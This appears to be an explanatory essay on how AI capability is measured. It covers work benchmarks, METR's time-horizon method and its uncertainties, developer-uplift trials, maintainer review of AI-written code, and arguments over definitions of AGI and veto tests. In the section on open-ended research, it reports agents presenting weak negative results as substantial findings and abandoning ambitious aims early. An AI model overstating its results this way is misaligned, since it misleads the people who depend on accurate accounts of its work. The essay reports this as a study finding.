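*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer and more varied projects. Its 240 projects, all previously completed by freelancers, include video animation, architectural plans, product designs and small games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

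| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What a success means | A professional finds the work as good as an expert's, or better | A reasonable client would accept the work in place of the freelancer's |
| Best system at launch | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | Manus, 2.5% |
| GPT-5 at launch | 38.8% | 1.7% |

In the autumn of 2025, the same model matched or beat experts on more than a third of GDPval tasks but failed almost all of the Remote Labor Index projects. The gap widened at first. By the end of that year, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts on 70.9% of GDPval tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 had raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to only 3.75%, or nine of 240 projects. These models are now a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

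The results differ partly because the tasks call for different kinds of product. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models produce easily. Many of the freelance projects end in a video or 3D design, which requires a model to operate specialist software and notice when the result looks wrong.

The length of a project matters too, because a client may need every part to be right. If a project has ten parts and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. With twenty parts, this falls to 12%. A model could therefore be fairly good at the separate steps of freelance work and still score close to zero on whole projects.

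Neither test is a fair sample of all paid work. Freelance sites have many design and media projects, while GDPval favors occupations whose work fits in a file. Both also give the model a finished brief, so neither tests whether it can find out what a vague client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results on GDPval, which suggests that they would do worse if nobody had collected the relevant facts for them.

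GDPval could already distinguish between the leading models in 2025, while the Remote Labor Index could not, because GPT-5 and Manus were only two projects apart. The Index's results were still a useful warning against reading a GDPval score as the share of jobs a model could take over. Zhu's finding that GDPval scores rise and fall with scores on academic benchmarks is also only about how models rank.

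### METR's time horizon

METR replaces the percentage with a length of time. It first estimates how long skilled people take to do each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve to predict the model's chance of success from the human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

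Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that chance is 50%, and METR calls $h$ the model's 50% time horizon.

For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. It should complete 77% of the tasks that take a person one hour, and 23% of those that take 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant for someone who can't check every result.

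AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, discusses the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon is the time a person would take to do a task, not how long Opus can work before it breaks down, and Opus might finish such a task in twenty minutes. The figure also doesn't mean that Opus can do half of everything an office worker does in an afternoon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart of horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, but a set of software tasks can't establish this.

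In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but those two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, so we shouldn't expect the doubling times to match exactly.

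### Why long horizons are hard to measure

A model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, can be estimated precisely only if the tasks include many that the model fails. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its time horizon lies beyond most of the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more.

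The uncertainty had become large by Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, had often guessed the human times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, but the comparison is loose because of the harder tasks.

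Properly measuring how long tasks take people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take specialists at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks would become too short to measure the best models soon after the specialists finished them.

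The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer.

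METR's trend could understate the rate of progress if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks. METR's times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical expert, and newer models would have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the straight line that METR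 assumes, so the problem mostly affects comparisons with older models.

### The same models inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies give agents large amounts of real work, and some of these companies have begun to publish the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) includes data on how the company's own researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Applying METR's method to these tasks would give a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's checkable tasks.

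The difference is much larger at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared his estimates of the horizons METR's chart implies for OpenAI's and Google's models with each company's internal data. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His other figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

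Naam concludes that the chart badly misrepresents what AI can do at work. But he inferred the horizons on his side of the comparison, which METR didn't measure, from the models' values on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An error in that conversion would carry over to the ratios.

Impossible tasks could also explain some of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks people give an agent can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall. For the invented model with a 4-hour horizon, this lowers the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 10. The 50% horizon falls by only about a third, to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Test designers remove impossible tasks, so a test and a workplace could give very different 80% horizons even if the agent were equally able in both.

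That wouldn't make the internal figures wrong, because a manager who hands out tasks doesn't know in advance which are impossible, and a low success rate is still a reason to check the results. But it does make a ratio of 33 a poor measure of how much METR exaggerates the models' ability.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The time a task takes a human can't by itself predict such differences unless the coding tasks were all much longer.

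### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success from many features of a task at once. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as attention, abstraction, knowledge of natural science, or thinking about what other people believe. A language model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, with 0 meaning that the question doesn't need that ability at all.

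They then looked at how each of 15 models did as each demand increased. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR uses the same idea, but with one scale instead of 18. A model might reach level 4 on scientific knowledge but only level 2 on planning. We would expect it to fail a question that demands a lot of planning, even if the question requires very little knowledge and comes from a benchmark on which the model usually does well.

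Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the ratings of questions and whether a model had answered them correctly. The program then used a new question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that such predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Predictions based on the ratings were better than those based on a question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks that weren't used in training.

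Predicting whether a model will answer correctly with 88% accuracy is less impressive if the model gets most questions right. If it answers 80% correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The method's advantage over others on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence that the ratings capture something useful, but those tasks were also benchmark questions. Raters can see what a written question demands, but they may not know what a real project demands until something goes wrong halfway through.

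The method could make company data more useful. If OpenAI's researchers rated their training-run checks and inference problems on the same scales, they could find out whether the coding tasks demand more of some ability or the agents just lack practice with that code.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Time horizons and demand ratings describe a model working alone, but a company may care more about how much faster its staff work with the model's help. METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 to measure this kind of effect.

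In one study, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

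Few people would have predicted this from the models' scores on programming benchmarks, which were already high. The two results are compatible because a benchmark problem comes with everything the model needs, while these developers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. The developers were also fast without help, so writing prompts and correcting the answers could easily take more time than the models saved.

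The trial is out of date because much better models have replaced those the developers used. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Returning developers worked about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR didn't trust these estimates, since many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gains may well have been larger. The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI had become more useful to them, though developers in the first trial were badly wrong about how much it helped.

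A newer design compares people using different AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

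In this study, people did produce better work with the model that had the better benchmark scores. The design doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The result also covers only one task, which was favorable to AI because anyone can time a script and try again.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In most software jobs, someone has to maintain the code after it works. To measure how much this matters, METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects judge 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 as solutions to the benchmark's tasks.

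The maintainers' judgments were an imperfect standard because people disagree about code, so METR mixed in human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for that rate, METR estimated that about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some broke other parts of the project or didn't fully fix the problem, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

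Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of the problems, and maintainers would accept half of those solutions. The model would score 80%, but a project would get usable code in only 40% of cases. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing solutions, the benchmark would still rank the models correctly. METR found some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, although the evidence for this trend was weaker than the evidence that acceptance was lower than test scores.

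An earlier METR study had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the developer trial and passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to merge. Many needed only better documentation, tests or formatting.

Both studies gave the agent only one attempt. Human developers normally get comments on a rejected change and fix it, and an agent could do the same. The studies therefore show that test pass rates overstate how much usable code a model produces on its own, but they don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Newer agents may also do much better.

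### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The maintainers were judging qualities that a program can't easily score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is part of a wider pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks will become worse guides to real work as models improve, because most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score.

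Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The answers weren't on the web, so the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, were asked to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credits for experiments.

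The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

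The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewers' criticisms matched ones the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings, though they needed better experiments. So the models could recognize many faults in a paper but didn't respond to them well.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach, though grades this low are hard to explain by a reviewer's taste. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a bad harness is a less likely explanation.

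Ordinary peer review would be a weaker test, even though it is blind. Two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions when the NeurIPS conference had them review the same papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

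METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Together with the near-chance results on *TASTE*, these findings are strong evidence that a gap exists, at least in research.

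Showing that the gap is growing is harder, because it requires measuring both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks at least twice. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single summer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and suggests that developers' training on checkable answers may explain it. We would expect this if the gap were growing, but Epoch AI didn't measure progress on hard-to-check tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks and report that models are improving on them too.

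A gap in scores can also widen when the distance between the underlying abilities hasn't changed. Suppose that scores follow the logistic curve and that models' ability at open-ended tasks stays the same distance behind their ability at checkable ones. An early model might score 2% on checkable tasks and close to 0% on open-ended ones, a later model 73% and 27%, and a still later one 98% and 88%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 46 and then shrink to 10.

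A task can also be both open-ended and checkable. Proving an open conjecture is open-ended research, but a computer can check a finished proof, and AI systems have now proved several such conjectures. So open-endedness itself is probably not the obstacle. The agents in the shadow study had no equivalent of a proof checker, and had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was convincing and when to start again.

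Much paid work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a research paper. A client can reject a design, and a maintainer can ask for changes, but these judgments come late and take someone's time. The most useful evidence about such work would come from giving successive models new projects of the same difficulty and having similar people judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this for research, with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

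## Whether simple tasks should be required before claims of broad capability are accepted

It takes months to find out how a model performs on real work, so people look for quicker ways to check a claim that it is broadly capable. One popular idea is to reject the claim if the model can't do something that most people can, such as make a basic drawing, no matter how high its other scores are.

A requirement that systems pass tasks "most people" can do is too vague to judge. "Most people" could mean 51% of adults or 99%, and a failure could be one bad answer or a problem that persists when testers repeat the task. An exact version might be that a system should not be accepted as broadly capable if it keeps failing, in every fair format, a task that at least 95% of adults can do. Drawing a recognizable house probably qualifies as such a task, but drawing a working bicycle does not, because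 about half of Lawson's non-experts got it wrong.

### The case for a veto

In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg, who helped popularize the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. If the bar were lower, a system could qualify while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, and if it were much higher, many people would fall short even though we consider people generally intelligent.

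Legg would test for AGI in two stages. Testers first give the system a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know typical human performance. A single failure rules the system out. If it passes everything, a team spends a few months looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team can look inside the system. If they find nothing, he would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

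The second stage deals with a weakness of any fixed list: a developer can build a system that does everything on the list and little else. Legg had described the same approach in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Patel asked whether finishing Minecraft or getting full marks on MMLU would be enough, and Legg said that no single thing would be.

Legg's examples in the podcast were learning a new job over time, judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He didn't single out drawing. His remarks are a year old, and newer models may no longer have some of these problems.

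The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a similar demand because he distrusts benchmarks. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, a 2023 reply to Legg, he argued that a high score means little when the training data is secret, since the answers may be in it. He pointed to ordinary abilities that had no satisfactory benchmark, such as answering questions about a new film, learning a game from brief instructions, and coping with unusual situations on the road. On this argument, a simple task is useful mainly because developers haven't prepared for it. The game example is now outdated, since GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games without instructions, but outsiders still don't know what is in the training data.

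Marcus also thinks Legg's standard is too low. People are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. He wants a general intelligence to be at least as reliable and resourceful as people, so a system that passed every simple task might still not satisfy him.

Another reason for a veto is that one gap can limit everything else a system does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, 2025) compares a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. Its example is a system that scores 90% overall but can't store new long-term memories. The system would have a kind of amnesia and would have to relearn the context of its work in every conversation.

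This supports rejecting a claim of broad capability over a failed simple task only when the task tests an ability that many other tasks depend on. Memory is clearly such an ability. Drawing probably isn't, because a system that can't draw could still do most office work. But a model may draw badly because it reasons poorly about space, which would also affect how it lays out a web page or reads a floor plan.

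A less drastic option is to let a weakness count for more without letting it decide everything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general ability as being adequate across all domains, and varies an exponent $p$ when it combines a system's scores. The standard formula for an average of this kind is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the weakest scores, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, as it would under a veto. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0% for storing long-term memories. Its ordinary average over the ten areas was 57%. With $p = 0.5$ it would be 49%, and as $p$ approaches 0 it falls to zero. GPT-5's abilities are the same in each case,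 but $p$ changes how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, and we can't determine the right value of $p$ from test results.

### The case against

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson wrote an account of their argument for the University of California, where all four work. She reports that they begin by saying general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, because even experts have gaps in their own fields, or cover every task, because no person can do everything. They say it also doesn't have to work as a human mind does or surpass one. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

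They would judge machines as we judge each other, by three levels of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary science, which very few people achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two levels. They also think it would be wrong to reject a claim of broad capability over one missing skill, just as it would be wrong to mark people down because they can't move eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

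This is a good argument against requiring a system to do *everything*, but Legg asks only for what people can typically do. The fact that nobody can do everything doesn't show that a system can fail at ordinary things and still be generally intelligent. To show that, we need examples of generally intelligent people who lack an ordinary ability.

Many intelligent people cannot do some simple tasks. Someone who has been blind from birth will fail any test that involves looking at a picture. Johnson reports that Chen and his co-authors use the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking could not have drawn a house by hand in his later decades, and nobody thought this counted against his intelligence, so drawing can't be necessary for general intelligence.

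A defender of the veto could reply that these people understand shapes and space but lack a way of seeing or moving. A blind person can learn the layout of a bicycle by touch, and Hawking could have dictated where each line of a drawing should go. A fair test would allow both. A language model that writes SVG is already dictating where the lines go, so a lack of hands doesn't excuse it if it puts the wheels in the wrong place. This reply is fairly convincing, but it replaces the drawing requirement with a broader one, that a system must show spatial understanding in some way. Even that is too strict for some people, since a stroke can leave a person unable to copy a simple figure but still able to speak and reason well.

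Despite these cases, we can still learn something from a model's failure. When a person can't see, we have good reason to expect that their other abilities are intact, because we know a lot about people. We know much less about how abilities go together in machines, so an unexpected gap in a model is a reason to look for others.

The comparison with individual people is also a weaker defense of models for some gaps than for others. Plenty of capable people can't draw, but someone who couldn't form any new long-term memories would need constant help, so the comparison is a poor defense of any current model that still has that weakness. Olympiad questions are also easy to train on, so Marcus's worry about preparation applies to the evidence for the second step.

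Some critics think Chen and his co-authors have mostly answered a question about words. *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and says that the question itself is the bigger problem. Someone could agree that models have a general sort of intelligence and still deny that they are AGI as Legg defines it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level" because people differ enormously in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them. This objection applies equally to Legg's use of "typically".

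### Why a long list of easy tasks is hard

Suppose a developer must show that a system can do 20 simple tasks, and that it passes each one with an independent probability of 0.95. The probability that it passes all of them is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

A system that is very good at every task in the test would still fail it almost two times in three. With 1,000 tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.93% on each one to have an even chance of passing them all.

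If the failures are random slips, testers can solve this problem by giving each task three times and requiring at least two successes. The chance of passing a task rises from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of passing all 20 from 36% to 86%. A system that can't do one of the tasks will still fail, as it should.

The same calculation raises a problem for the veto when applied to people. If 95% of adults could do each of 20 tasks, and being unable to do one task were unrelated to being unable to do another, only 36% could do all 20. Retries wouldn't help those who lack an ability. The real share would be higher, because people who can't do one task tend to be less able to do others. But a long enough list would still exclude most adults, even if nearly everyone found each task easy. One online post makes this objection in its title, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*.

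Legg's second stage is even harder for an individual to pass. If a team spent two months studying one ordinary adult, they would almost certainly find something that most other adults can do and this one can't. Legg presents his standard as one that typical people meet, but while a typical person would meet it on any given task, very few would meet it on all of them.

### What the definitions require

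Definitions of AGI differ in how much weight they give to a single failure and in whether they count making pictures at all.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks. It must also be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed, but it doesn't need a body. Legg is a co-author, but this definition is less strict than his own because a system can fail some tasks and still qualify.

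The definition from Morris and colleagues doesn't mention drawing. If drawing is one of the tasks, the standard is high, because they compare a system only with adults who have the skill. They would judge a model's English against that of fluent speakers, so presumably they would judge its drawings against those of people who can draw. They also want testers to choose tasks that people value in real life, which drawing a labeled diagram would fit better than drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

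Morris and colleagues are cautious about short lists of required tasks. Marcus proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. They accept that failing some of these may show that a system isn't an AGI, but doubt that passing all five would show that it is. The cooking task also requires a robot.

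Their scheme has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five levels, based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered. On such a scale, failing one simple task might lower a system's level slightly or not at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much more specific. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide this into ten areas based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Each area is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. Several of the points depend on making pictures:

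| Task | Points |
|---|---|
| Generate simple images, complicated images and short videos | 3 |
| Draw as many different designs as possible in 60 seconds | 1 |
| Use a mouse quickly, for example to sketch a rough outline of a T-Rex | 1 |
| Edit or finish a picture | 1 |
| Reproduce a layout or diagram from memory after a delay | 1 |

A system that could do everything except make pictures would therefore score 93 to 95, depending on how strictly the tester marked the last two, and would not count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need tools to produce a complicated image, while an AI can generate one directly. They include the task because they consider turning abstract ideas into new pictures a critical part of general intelligence today.

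These points don't all test what Willison's pelican tests. A chatbot with an image generator attached could probably produce the golden retriever in a park without working out where any of its legs should go. The T-Rex task is closer, because the system has to decide where to move the pointer, though it is supposed to measure speed.

Their list also contains simple tasks that current models are known to fail. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must, among other requirements, score over 80% on ClockBench, which tests whether it can read clock faces. No model had reached that score by September 2026, so none then available could qualify as an AGI under this definition.

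Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) come to almost the opposite conclusion about pictures in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Legg and Morris. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, attention, learning and social cognition. One faculty, "generation", covers text, speech, actions and thoughts. They mention generating images directly only as something that AI systems can do and people can't. A system could thus match human cognition without this ability, although it might still need to draw by controlling a pointer or a robot arm.

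They say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. One bad drawing wouldn't matter unless it were part of a generally poor result in perception, generation or planning. This seems better than rejecting a claim of broad capability over a single task, because testers would measure each faculty with many tasks in different formats, and an odd failure on one would have little effect.

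The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. One example profile is a system that scores above the median person in all ten faculties. Such a system would be more evenly capable than the great majority of people in the sample, because few of them would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, about 9% would be.

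### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking whether models are intelligent. They think the concept is too unstable to measure and that there is no fixed set of tasks that captures it. They would measure generality instead, which they define as a model's expected performance over all the tasks in its environment:

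$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right].$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model *M* does on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability that each task comes up. The score does not require success on any particular task. If one request in 10,000 is for a drawing in code, a model that always fails at these drawings scores 0.0001 lower than if it always did them perfectly.

An average like this can hide the failures that concern supporters of the veto. Dhar and colleagues point out that of two models with the same average, one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also look at how success changes with difficulty, and measure how widely a model's successes are spread across the range of difficulty. They consider a model more general when this spread is smaller.

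Suppose tasks have ten levels of difficulty. Model A succeeds at every task in levels 1 to 5 and none above, while Model B succeeds at half the tasks in every level. Both average 50%, but B's successes are about twice as spread out across the levels, so A counts as about twice as general. That fits the intuition that a model shouldn't fail easy tasks.

Now suppose model C fails everything in levels 1 to 5 and succeeds at everything in levels 6 to 10. Its successes are as tightly grouped as A's, so it gets the same value for generality. To tell A from C, we have to look at the whole curve of success against difficulty. That curve also depends on whether difficulty is based on people or on models. Clock reading would be near the easy end if it were based on people, and much further along if it were based on models.

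The proposal still improves on the veto in one way, by making testers say which tasks matter and how much. But somebody has to choose $Q$. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point about AGI claims in general, arguing that performance is only as general as the set of tasks and that the party making the claim chooses that set.

### What one failure refutes

That paper also notes that people define AGI as exceeding human ability on "any" or "most" cognitive tasks. The two definitions require very different evidence.

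| Claim about a system | Does one robust failure at an ordinary task refute it? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It can do any cognitive task that a person can | Yes | A broad suite of tasks, then a determined search for failures |
| It performs well across most tasks | No | Its success rate on a fair sample of tasks |
| It is as generally intelligent as some people are | No, because individuals have gaps too | A profile of strengths and gaps that a capable person could have |
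| It learns new tasks as efficiently as people do | Only if it still fails after the same practice | Unfamiliar tasks, with a count of the practice it needed |

Some people do define AGI the way the first claim does. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The words "pretty much" leave room for a few exceptions.

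When a failure doesn't refute a claim, its effect on our confidence depends on the task. Suppose that we start with even odds that a system is broadly capable in some agreed sense. If 90% of broadly capable systems and 50% of other systems can do a certain task, a pass raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%,$$

and a failure lowers it to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

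Now suppose that only 60% of broadly capable systems can do the task. A failure then lowers the probability that a system is broadly capable from 50% to 44%. Deciding that any system that fails cannot be broadly capable assumes that the 60% is 100%, which would lower the probability to zero. A task is therefore a sensible requirement only if broadly capable systems rarely fail it, and evaluators need to find out how often they do before requiring it.

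The limited evidence on drawing points to the weaker case. Willison's pelican drawings are no longer a good guide to which model is better, which suggests that the two pass rates are now close, so neither a good drawing nor a bad one should change our minds much.

### When a required task becomes a training target

If regulators or customers required a particular drawing, developers would train their models to produce it. In the podcast, Legg describes a similar process in ordinary training, where models learn visual reasoning when researchers collect data that calls for it. After two days of training, a small model overtook much larger ones at drawing in code.

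Suppose that after training, 98% of broadly capable systems and 95% of all others can do the task. A pass now raises the probability that a system is broadly capable from 50% to only 51%. A failure still lowers it to 29%, but failures have become rare. The requirement would do little except identify developers who had not prepared for the task.

Training on a required task isn't cheating if the model really learns to do it, but the training may not improve the other abilities that people wanted the requirement to show. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that testers rephrase questions or use similar but different ones, and they generally treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability. These changes help against memorized answers, but they don't help much if a developer has trained a model on every sort of drawing and nothing else that people find easy.

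### Drawing simple tasks at random

An alternative is to keep the simple tasks but stop announcing in advance which ones will be used. An independent group could build a pool of, say, 10,000 tasks, each of which at least 95% of a large sample of adults had completed successfully. For each test, the group would choose 200 at random, then publish them afterwards and never reuse them. The tasks might include drawing, reading a clock, following directions or noticing that a friend is annoyed. Burnell and colleagues recommend several of the same safeguards, including secret tasks, independent checks and a variety of formats.

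A developer could still prepare by training on simple tasks of every kind. But to do well on a random selection, the model would have to become good at nearly all of them, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

The result would be a failure rate that anyone can interpret. If a system failed 4 of the 200 tasks, its estimated failure rate on the whole pool would be 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. If it failed none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. Ordinary adults could take the same test, and by construction they would get at least 95% right on average. A system with four failures would be doing about as well as they do, even if one failure was a drawing of a house, whereas a veto would reject the claim on the same result.

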